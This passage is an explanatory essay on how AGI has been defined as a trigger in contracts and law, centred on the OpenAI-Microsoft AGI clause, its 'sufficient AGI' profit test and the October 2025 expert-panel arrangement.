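# Definitions of AGI as triggers in contracts and law

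## What a trigger clause needs, and how AGI has been defined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. The term began as a name for a research ambition, and researchers still have no agreed test for it. Companies and lawmakers have nevertheless written AGI, or some stand-in for it, into contracts and laws. When an AI system reaches a stated level, a licence may end, an investor may owe money, or a developer may take on new legal duties. The best-known case is a contract between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its investor Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes the clause under which AGI's arrival would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

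A stated event that changes rights or duties in this way is a trigger.

### The parts of a trigger

Triggers are common in ordinary contracts. Suppose a couple hire a builder and agree to pay the last tenth of the price when the house is complete. Completion is the event, and payment is the consequence. The decider, perhaps the architect, determines whether the house is complete. The architect needs a standard of evidence, which might require only a walk round the house or might also require the wiring to pass a test. The builder will want a route for disputes in case the architect unreasonably refuses, and both sides will want an expiry date so that the final payment isn't still in dispute ten years later.

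Public claims about AGI usually lack most of these parts. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Leaving these out does little harm in a press briefing, but a contract needs them so that somebody can identify the day on which the licence ended.

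OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, contains an incomplete trigger. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Its example of a "triggering condition" is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The consequence is fairly clear, but OpenAI didn't specify whose estimate of the odds counts or what it should be based on, leaving those details to "case-by-case agreements".

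### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "No faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. Anyone with a speedometer can apply the rule, but 50 may be far too fast on ice. The standard allows for ice, but leads to an argument afterwards about what was reasonable that night. Writing a rule requires the drafters to do the hard thinking in advance, which a standard leaves to the decider.

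Drafters also choose between describing a capability directly and using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Examples include profit and training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Proxies make for easy rules because they are numbers, but they can fail to track the capability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects profit as a measure because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. A profit trigger could therefore fire without AGI. It could also fail to fire for an AGI that is never deployed. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", notes that a system capable of valuable work may earn nothing because legal, ethical or social obstacles keep it out of use.

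A direct test of capability can also give a number, but that number may depend on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which an AI agent explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goal for itself. The foundation behind it published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If a contract's trigger were only "80% on ARC-AGI-3", each party could produce an official result in its own favour, and they would be left to dispute which result counts as evidence.

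### Expert determination

Two companies that disagree about whether a trigger has been met can ask a court to rule. A judge then decides under public rules of procedure, usually with a right of appeal. The companies can instead agree in advance to use arbitration, which is private but still fairly formal. According to LegalVision, each side presents its evidence to an arbitrator or a panel, who makes a binding decision.

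Expert determination is less formal still. A contract clause sends a question or dispute to an outside expert, whose answer both sides must accept as final (Saidov, 2020, *Challenging a Third-Party Expert Determination*). The subjects are usually routine. Snodin (2022), in *Arbitration versus Expert Determination*, lists rent reviews and share valuations among the matters that contracts commonly send to an arbitrator or an expert. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, has used the procedure in its standard contracts for years and stresses that experts apply their own expertise to reach a decision.

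An expert's decision usually stands even if it is wrong. English courts have no inherent power to supervise experts as they supervise arbitrators, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Unless the contract provides otherwise, a party can generally challenge the decision only for fraud, partiality or a material departure from instructions, and Ashurst's *Expert Determination* states explicitly that a mere mistake is not a ground. Parties often add an exception for "manifest error", but the English courts have confined it to "oversights and blunders so obvious as to admit of no difference of opinion". An expert is unlikely to make such an obvious error about AGI, because almost everything about the subject is open to dispute. The expert may not have to give reasons either, in which case the losing party cannot see where the mistake lies.

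This finality may not extend to the meaning of the contract. Ashurst's guide to Australian law separates matters of opinion from the contract's meaning, and treats as critical whether the parties agreed to accept the expert's view on both. Whether a system prepares tax returns better than accountants do is a matter of opinion that experts are well placed to judge. Whether the word "work" in a definition of AGI covers plumbing is a question about what the contract means. A panel of computer scientists has no special skill at interpreting contracts, and the side that lost on that point might well ask a court to find that the panel had answered the wrong question.

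### The Charter definition

The Charter also contains OpenAI's definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each phrase leaves something for a decider to settle, even though the definition sounds like a test.

The Charter definition gives no scale for "highly autonomous". One system might work alone for an hour before a person checks the result, and another for a week. Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI and grade it separately in six levels, because a developer may build an AGI and choose not to let it run unsupervised. Under the Charter definition, a company could argue that its system is not AGI because of how the company chose to deploy it. This is awkward in a trigger because one party can then influence whether the event occurs.

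"Outperform" leaves unclear which humans set the bar: the average worker, the skilled worker or the best in the field. It also leaves unclear whether a system that does equal work at a tenth of the cost outperforms anyone, and whether the humans in the comparison may use AI tools. Morris and colleagues treat that last point as an open question even for a scientific benchmark. They also judge that the Charter's threshold best fits their "Virtuoso" level, which starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the Charter's wording doesn't itself require a bar that high.

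"Most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, and whoever decides must first choose whether to count tasks, jobs, hours or wages.

The phrase "economically valuable work" leaves the most room for interpretation. On a plain reading, it includes bricklaying and nursing, since people pay for both. Morris and colleagues lean toward excluding physical work, because OpenAI shut down its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests that the company did not have such work in mind.

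Two parties can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is AGI if they disagree about which work the definition covers. Suppose desk work earns 60% of all wages in an economy and physical work earns 40%. A new AI system beats humans at 80% of desk work, measured by wages, but can do no physical work. To qualify as AGI, it must beat humans at "most" work, which here means more than half. If only desk work counts, the system scores 80% and is AGI. If all work counts, it scores 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% and is not.

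The second verdict could also change easily. On the all-work reading, the system would need to win at just over 83% of desk work (0.50 ÷ 0.60) to qualify, so a modest upgrade would be enough. Its score could also fall if it competes so well that desk wages drop. If desk work came to earn only half of all wages, the same system would go from 48% to 40%. A careful drafter would therefore use wage figures from a fixed year.

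OpenAI's other statements would not help a decider much. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or economic value. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

### Two attempts at measurement

Researchers have proposed more structured definitions, but these measure different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance. It did not meet those based on a ladder of capabilities, psychological testing or the ability to learn new skills, and the economic definitions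 could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. It does show how much the answer can depend on the choice of definition.

"Levels of AGI" is the main example of a ladder. It grades systems by breadth and depth, and measures depth as a percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. Physical tasks do not count towards the requirement, and a system can meet it by demonstrating that it can do the tasks, without being deployed. The paper placed the chatbots of September 2023 at the lowest AI level, "Emerging".

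This answers two questions that the Charter wording leaves open, namely which humans are meant and whether physical work counts. It does not list tasks, and Morris and colleagues decline to propose a benchmark. They also hesitate to fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, saying only that it will probably be very high but not 100%. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, which is sensible in science, but in a contract it would allow the test to become harder after both sides have signed. A party that wanted to deny that AGI had been reached could keep looking for tasks that people can do and the system cannot.

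Hendrycks and colleagues give a more quantitative definition. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. Their measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They take ten domains from the theory, each worth 10 points, and adapt human tests to score AI models. A total of 100% counts as AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

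| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A contract could cite a score like this, but the decider would still have much to settle. The weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage and rescaling would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 52%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weighting because a system that retains nothing between sessions can still collect points everywhere else. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90%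 with no long-term memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. A drafter who thought 100% too strict and chose 90% could therefore write a trigger that such a system satisfies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, avoids this problem. It requires a system to match the median human in each of ten faculties, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*).

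Grading is the larger difficulty. The Hendrycks test is a list of task descriptions with examples, and the authors expect different people to give different scores. They also think some workarounds mask a weakness, such as using a search tool to make up for poor recall. A company whose licence income depended on the result would surely argue about whether its model may use such workarounds. A contract would also have to name the version of the Hendrycks paper it relies on, because *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes GPT-5's total score as 58%, a point above the figure in the current text.

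The scores are also old. The page Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its figures for a frontier model from their table. To rule on GPT-6 Astra under this definition, a decider would need to commission a new grading, and the parties would first have to agree on who should do it.

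## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to mid-2025

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion with an option to add a second billion. In return it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to sell OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. When OpenAI announced the deal, it said it would license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the contract had to establish where "pre-AGI" ended.

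### The 2019 contract

The contract stayed private for almost seven years, until early May 2026, when lawyers published it as an exhibit in the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The U.S. District Court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required them to publish admitted exhibits each day. The contract runs to 36 pages and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

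The contract repeats the Charter definition, including its gaps, but refers to "a system" where the Charter refers to "systems". If OpenAI sold separate AI agents for law, accounting, programming and customer service, and together they outperformed humans at most paid work, the Charter's plural would easily cover them. Under the contract, Microsoft could argue that no single agent is AGI, and OpenAI could answer that one system may have many parts. The change may have been only grammatical, but a lawyer with billions of dollars at stake would surely try the argument.

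OpenAI's board had the sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the directors owed it no duty. In a term sheet prepared for investors in August 2018, included in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI warned that the duties of the nonprofit's directors "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit". The directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of investors' profits, and declaring AGI was one way to do so.

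The board was also an odd choice because directors need to know what the company's systems can do to declare AGI, and OpenAI's directors often didn't. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media, according to GeekWire's account of deposition testimony. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". In practice the directors would have had to rely on evidence from the company's managers, who had their own reasons to want or not want a declaration.

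Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, writes that Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology, which seems to mean all of it. TechRepublic reports more narrowly that Microsoft could go on using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. The narrower version is more likely to be right because it fits both the 2019 announcement, which covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's public page on its corporate structure, which for years excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

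The narrower loss would still have been severe. If the board had declared AGI when OpenAI released a new model, Microsoft could have kept the previous model in Copilot, its AI assistant, while OpenAI sold the new one to Microsoft's competitors. A year later, few people would have wanted the old model. Microsoft would also have missed any income from the new one. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9 Microsoft, OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) lists three sources of revenue that Microsoft had from the partnership by the time of the trial: payments for cloud services, a share of profits and a return on its equity.

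Another term made the clause more dangerous for Microsoft by limiting its ability to build a replacement. TechRepublic reports that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. The Decoder describes a broader ban, under which Microsoft could not pursue AGI itself at all until 2030. The narrower ban would have let Microsoft hire a separate team and keep OpenAI's methods away from it, although after years of sharing know-how, Microsoft would have struggled to prove that nothing had leaked. Under either version, Microsoft had to rely on a supplier that could decide on its own to stop supplying new models.

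### Sufficient AGI

By 2023 the clause put far more money at risk. In 2021 Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, and in January 2023 it committed another $10 billion, bringing the total to about $13 billion. In an April 2022 email, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with most of the profits. Nadella told the jury in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported from the trial.

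The 2023 agreement added a second, financial test, which WIRED later reported under the name "sufficient AGI". OpenAI's for-profit arm capped each investor's return, which limited the total that OpenAI could ever owe its early investors. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put this maximum at about $100 billion. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes at second hand, AGI would arrive "only when" OpenAI had systems that could generate that sum.

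This definition makes good sense as protection for an investor, though it is a strange description of intelligence. OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until it had a system capable of earning enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the most they could ever receive. The Verge's *OpenAI, Microsoft, and the $100 billion AGI question* (2024) called the $100 billion figure a tall task for a company with no path to profitability in sight.

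Because the definition used the word "ability", OpenAI only had to present evidence that its models could earn $100 billion, not that they had already done so, according to WIRED's account of July 2025. Microsoft had to agree, but could not unreasonably withhold its agreement.

That evidence would have consisted mostly of forecasts. If OpenAI had shown Microsoft a new model and a spreadsheet projecting profits of $20 billion a year for five years, Microsoft might have replied that competitors would release something similar within months and force prices down. Both positions are reasonable, and that would have been enough for Microsoft to refuse. Leases often let a landlord refuse a new tenant only on reasonable grounds, and courts generally ask whether a sensible landlord could have refused, even if others would have agreed. A judge taking the same approach to OpenAI's spreadsheet could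 have asked whether Microsoft's doubts were sensible without deciding what AGI is. Those doubts would have been easy to defend at the end of 2024, when OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

The reported wording also sets no time limit, which could have helped OpenAI by making the test easier to meet. A system that earns $2 billion a year would reach $100 billion in fifty years. Microsoft would have answered that no model stays on sale that long. A careful drafter would have set a period, such as five years from release, and stated whether "profits" are counted before or after the cost of training the next model.

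### Alternatives, or both required?

The reports disagree about how the profit test fitted with the older Charter test. In WIRED's June 2025 account, the two were separate routes. OpenAI's board could declare AGI on its own under the Charter wording, or OpenAI could assert that it had reached sufficient AGI, a claim Microsoft had to approve. In WIRED's July account, both tests had to be met before Microsoft lost anything. Other outlets split the same way. TechRepublic wrote that Microsoft was at risk once OpenAI declared AGI "or" the technology reached a set level of profitability, while The Decoder described the $100 billion profit test as an addition to the requirement that a system outperform humans.

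Whether the two tests were joined by "and" or "or" determines whether OpenAI's board could have cut off Microsoft's access to new models on its own. Suppose the board had declared AGI in July 2025. If either test was enough, Microsoft would have lost the next model at once, and its only remedy would have been to sue and argue that the board had misread the definition or acted in bad faith. If OpenAI had to pass both tests, the declaration alone would have changed nothing, because OpenAI would still have needed evidence of $100 billion in potential profits, which Microsoft could have refused to accept.

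The 2019 contract cannot settle the point, because the parties added the profit test four years later. The best documentary evidence is The Information's account of what OpenAI told its investors. The phrase "only when" makes the profit test a necessary condition, which favours "both".

Commercial logic also suggests that both tests had to be met. If the tests were alternatives, OpenAI could always have chosen the one that its own board decided, and Microsoft's right to approve the other would have been worth almost nothing. Microsoft was investing $10 billion at the time and is unlikely to have accepted such a weak right.

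On balance, the parties probably required both tests, though there is one good argument for "or". Microsoft tried hard in 2025 to have the clause deleted, which looks odd if it already had a strong defence against any declaration. But Microsoft might reasonably have wanted to avoid relying on a defence that could fail in court. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire, so a forecast of huge profits would have been harder each year to call unreasonable.

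The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, but that OpenAI's board could move to end the access by deciding that AGI had arrived. This is more plausible than what a source told the same outlet in 2024, as The Decoder relays, which was that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft would have lost little from a declaration before 2030, and the next year's dispute would make no sense.

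### The $92 billion return

In a January 2023 memo that emerged at the trial, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave its board a projected return of $92 billion on the cumulative $13 billion investment, about seven times the money. According to a footnote, the sum would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the $92 billion as a target. Nadella confirmed the figures in court and said that the return could just as easily have been zero.

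Growth of 20% a year adds up quickly. If the first increase came in 2025, the figure would have grown as follows.

| After the increase in | Return, $ billion |
|---|---|
| (starting figure) | 92 |
| 2025 | 110 |
| 2026 | 132 |
| 2027 | 159 |
| 2028 | 191 |
| 2030 | 275 |
| 2035 | 684 |

It doubles in four years, as Musk's lawyer brought out in court, and by 2035 it is more than seven times the original figure.

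The $92 billion figure may be connected to the AGI test. The profit test was based on the most that early investors could receive, Microsoft was by far the largest of them, and $92 billion is close to $100 billion. If $92 billion was the cap on Microsoft's return, and if the contract tied the test to the caps rather than to a fixed sum, then the profit required to meet the definition of AGI would have risen by 20% every year.

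A rising threshold would have been much harder to meet than a fixed one. A system that earned $50 billion a year in profit would meet a fixed threshold of $100 billion after two years. If the threshold started at $100 billion and rose by 20% a year, the same system would need five years, by which time it would have earned $250 billion against a threshold of $249 billion. A system that earned $40 billion a year would never qualify, because its total profit would never catch up with the threshold. OpenAI could therefore have built a system that did most of the world's desk work and still have failed the test because it charged too little.

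But neither GeekWire nor Bloomberg Law reports any testimony linking the $92 billion to the AGI test. That figure comes from a memo to Microsoft's own board, and the $100 billion from documents that OpenAI gave to investors. A company's projected return may also differ from the maximum its contract allows. The similarity of the two sums is a good reason to look for a link in the 2023 agreement, but it doesn't establish one.

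### The 2025 dispute

The clause caused little public trouble until OpenAI wanted to change its structure. On 27 December 2024, the company announced that it would end the arrangement that capped investors' profits. The 2019 deal had given Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes of structure. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. OpenAI was also raising money in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. That funding depended on completing the change by the end of 2025, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to get it, as GeekWire reported.

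So each company could block something that the other badly wanted. Microsoft could stop the restructuring, and OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI.

Nadella had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in a podcast interview in February 2025. He suggested that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. This standard has some merit, because an AI that outperforms people at most paid work should eventually show up in economic statistics, and a company can't raise world growth by choosing a convenient test. But Nadella ran the company that would lose most from an early declaration. World growth is normally around 3%, so by his standard OpenAI might have to wait a very long time after building AGI before anybody recognised it.

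In June 2025, the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software by itself. The agent would have to be better than an advanced human programmer.

A coding agent is a poor fit for the Charter test because programming is only one occupation, and programmers earn a small share of the world's wages. OpenAI would have had to argue that an agent able to write any software can also automate most other work. That is a prediction about what people will build with the agent, and it doesn't show that the agent already outperforms nurses or salespeople.

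The agent might have done better on the profit test. Suppose companies worldwide spend $1 trillion a year on programming, the agent captures a tenth of that spending, and OpenAI keeps a fifth of the revenue as profit. OpenAI would then make $20 billion a year, or $100 billion in five years. A product that almost no researcher would call general could therefore reach the profit threshold while falling well short of the definition. OpenAI could have tried to rely on the profit test alone if passing either test was enough, but a coding agent would probably have failed if it had to pass both.

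WIRED reported in June that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause and was considering walking away from the talks. That threat was credible because the existing contract gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, while OpenAI faced a deadline. OpenAI's threat to declare AGI was weaker than it looked. A declaration would almost certainly have led to a lawsuit, and few investors would want to put billions into a company in a legal fight with its main supplier of computing power.

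### The "Five Levels" paper

The same WIRED report described an unpublished internal OpenAI paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". The paper set out a scale for classifying how advanced AI systems are, similar to Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", and avoided committing to a single definition of AGI. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, and some of them cited the Microsoft contract as a reason OpenAI had held it back.

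A published scale of progress toward AGI could limit the arguments available to OpenAI in a dispute over whether it had reached AGI. Without one, a company is free to choose its argument when the dispute arises. If OpenAI published a paper placing its best models on the second of five levels, and its board declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers would ask which level the new model had reached and who had graded it. If the answer was the third, they would cite OpenAI's own descriptions of the fourth and fifth levels in court.

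A published scale could also have helped OpenAI. If a later model had clearly reached the top level, the board could have pointed to criteria it had set before anyone knew the result, which would have made a charge of bad faith much harder to sustain. A company that expected to reach AGI soon, by a standard outsiders would accept, could therefore benefit from publishing. The paper is a problem mainly for a company that wants to be able to declare AGI early.

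OpenAI denied that the contract had held the paper back and described the five levels as an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific research paper. The denial deserves some weight, since companies often shelve drafts, one of WIRED's sources said the paper fell short of technical standards, and the other sources were anonymous. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in denying the story. The evidence suggests that some people inside OpenAI saw the contract as a reason not to publish the paper, though it is unknown whether they made the decision.

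### Why the parties signed

There are three possible explanations. The companies may have disagreed about how soon AGI would come, OpenAI may have wanted vague wording as leverage, or nobody may have been able to write anything better.

The evidence for a disagreement about timing is strong, at least for 2019. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Court documents that GeekWire examined support this. In January 2018, Harry Shum, Microsoft's head of AI research, told colleagues that he had found no sign that AGI was close when he visited OpenAI the year before. The Verge's 2019 report on the deal also cited a survey in which leading researchers on average gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2099.

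OpenAI's leaders took the prospect far more seriously, enough to warn investors in their 2018 term sheet that it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". They advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Two parties who disagree about the odds of an event can both see a clause that depends on it as a bargain. The survey's 50% chance of AGI by 2099 implies about a 9% chance by the end of 2030 if the probability is spread evenly over the years. Suppose that losing OpenAI's later models would cost Microsoft $10 billion, and that keeping them would be worth the same to OpenAI. Using the survey's odds, Microsoft would expect the clause to cost it $900 million. If OpenAI put the chance at 40%, it would value the clause at $4 billion. Microsoft could then agree to the clause in exchange for better terms elsewhere, and each company would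 be better off by its own estimate.

Microsoft also expected to make its money elsewhere. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, wrote in July 2019 that OpenAI's profit cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". She expected the real gain to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wanted the deal because Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. He wrote in an email that he "got very, very worried" when he looked at the gap, and Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain "why I want us to do this". Given that worry, Microsoft was unlikely to hold up the deal over AGI, which most people expected only near the end of the century.

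Disagreement about when AGI would arrive explains why Microsoft accepted the clause in 2019. It explains less about 2023, when ChatGPT had made AGI look much closer and Microsoft's lawyers evidently wanted protection.

The theory that OpenAI wanted leverage fits 2025 much better than 2019. By 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval and had a clause it could threaten to use, and its executives were reportedly discussing how to do so. Lawyers call it strategic vagueness when a party deliberately leaves a term imprecise for its own benefit. But OpenAI had published its definition of AGI in a public Charter in April 2018, more than a year before the Microsoft deal, so it can hardly have designed the wording for use against Microsoft.

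OpenAI's early conduct doesn't suggest that it was keeping the clause as a threat, either. In February 2021, Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and was happy to move a long way from the term sheet. He had sounded more guarded in private in October 2020, when he told Musk that Microsoft still seemed the best way to raise billions "with the least compromise" and stressed that OpenAI kept the autonomy to release its own work. This suggests that he valued independence, which the clause served, but it isn't evidence that he wanted the definition to be vague.

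GeekWire cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft and OpenAI had put profit before a charitable mission, so they had little reason to look for emails about how to word the definition of AGI. If such emails exist, they may support a different account.

It may also be that nobody could have written a better clause, and for the definition this is largely right. In 2019 there was no scale of AGI that a lawyer could have copied into a contract. "Levels of AGI" appeared in 2023, and Hendrycks and colleagues published their percentage score in 2025. When the companies returned to the clause in 2023, with $10 billion at stake and good legal advice, they added a sum of money rather than a better description of intelligence. Apparently they couldn't find a good capability test, or didn't think one would hold up.

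Contracts have long sent difficult questions to neutral experts, and in 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft could have named a panel to decide whether AGI had been achieved, or at least agreed on a method for choosing one. They left the decision with OpenAI's board because OpenAI wanted its nonprofit to control AGI and Microsoft thought the question would never come up. The difficulty of defining intelligence did not force that choice. In October 2025, when the definition of AGI was as disputed as ever, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

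## The expert panel of October 2025 and the end of the clause in April 2026

The agreement of 28 October 2025 settled the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft accepted OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that sells shares but also has a stated public purpose. Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion. OpenAI gave up its power to decide alone that it had built AGI. It announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made.

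Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early because of one impressive model. But the panel could act only when OpenAI asked it to, and the companies announced no way for Microsoft or the panel itself to start the process. OpenAI could have built a system that most researchers would call AGI and kept quiet about it, although it had good financial reasons to speak up.

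### What still depended on AGI

Microsoft had three kinds of rights that AGI would end. First, it held exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud was the only one that offered OpenAI's models through an API, the interface that lets other software call a model. Second, it received a share of OpenAI's revenue, which Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts at 20%. Third, it had access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030 ended, whichever came first.

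OpenAI's announcement gave an end date only for the research methods. On an earnings call the next day, Microsoft told investors that the revenue share and both kinds of exclusivity would also last "until AGI or through 2030". Microsoft's version is probably more complete, since a listed company has to be careful about what it tells investors. If so, the panel could only end these terms early, because they would expire within about five years anyway.

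Verification of AGI could still have saved OpenAI billions of dollars. By the end of 2025, its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, well above its actual total for 2025. A 20% share of that rate is about $4 billion a year. If revenue had stayed at that level, verification at the end of 2026 would have saved OpenAI four years of payments, or $16 billion, while verification at the end of 2029 would have saved it only $4 billion. These figures ignore OpenAI's unexplained remark that it would make the payments "over a longer period of time". Revenue was growing fast, so the actual savings would have been larger.

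Microsoft's access to models and products no longer depended on AGI. The new agreement extended these rights through 2032 and included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Under the old contract, Microsoft risked being left with an ageing model while its competitors bought the new one. Under the new agreement, if the panel had verified a model in 2027, Microsoft could have put that model into Copilot and used its successors for another five years. OpenAI didn't explain what guardrails would be appropriate, and a company that wanted to hold back a powerful model might have cited that phrase to justify doing so.

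The definition of research methods was more open to dispute because it included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. If OpenAI built a model far better than anything on the market and kept it for its own researchers, and the panel verified it as AGI, Microsoft would lose its research rights. OpenAI could argue that these covered the model itself. Microsoft could answer that the agreement let it keep its rights to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Nolan understood the terms to deny Microsoft the weights of research models, a reading that favours OpenAI. Microsoft therefore still faced some risk of losing the newest model.

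### The limit on Microsoft's computing power

The old contract had also restricted Microsoft's own attempts to build AGI. Under the new one, Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies. A month earlier, it had begun buying AI from Anthropic, perhaps OpenAI's biggest rival, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

One restriction remained on Microsoft. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, the models would be "subject to compute thresholds". OpenAI gave no figure and said only that the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. The thresholds presumably set a maximum, but it is unclear from the wording whether they limit the size of the computer or the total number of operations in a training run.

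Such a limit would let Microsoft build ordinary products with OpenAI's methods but not use them to overtake OpenAI. It would also restrict Microsoft more as the industry grew. If the limit was ten times the largest training run of October 2025, and the largest runs grew fourfold each year, Microsoft would fall behind the leaders after about 20 months. By then it would have wanted either a model built without OpenAI's technology or a declaration of AGI.

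The limit on Microsoft applied only "prior to AGI being declared", whereas the revenue share lasted until the panel "verifies AGI". If these terms are read literally, a declaration that the panel later rejected would have freed Microsoft from the limit and gained OpenAI nothing. That would have been a useful penalty for declaring AGI too early, but the announcement is only a summary, and the contract may have been more carefully worded.

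### A panel without members or rules

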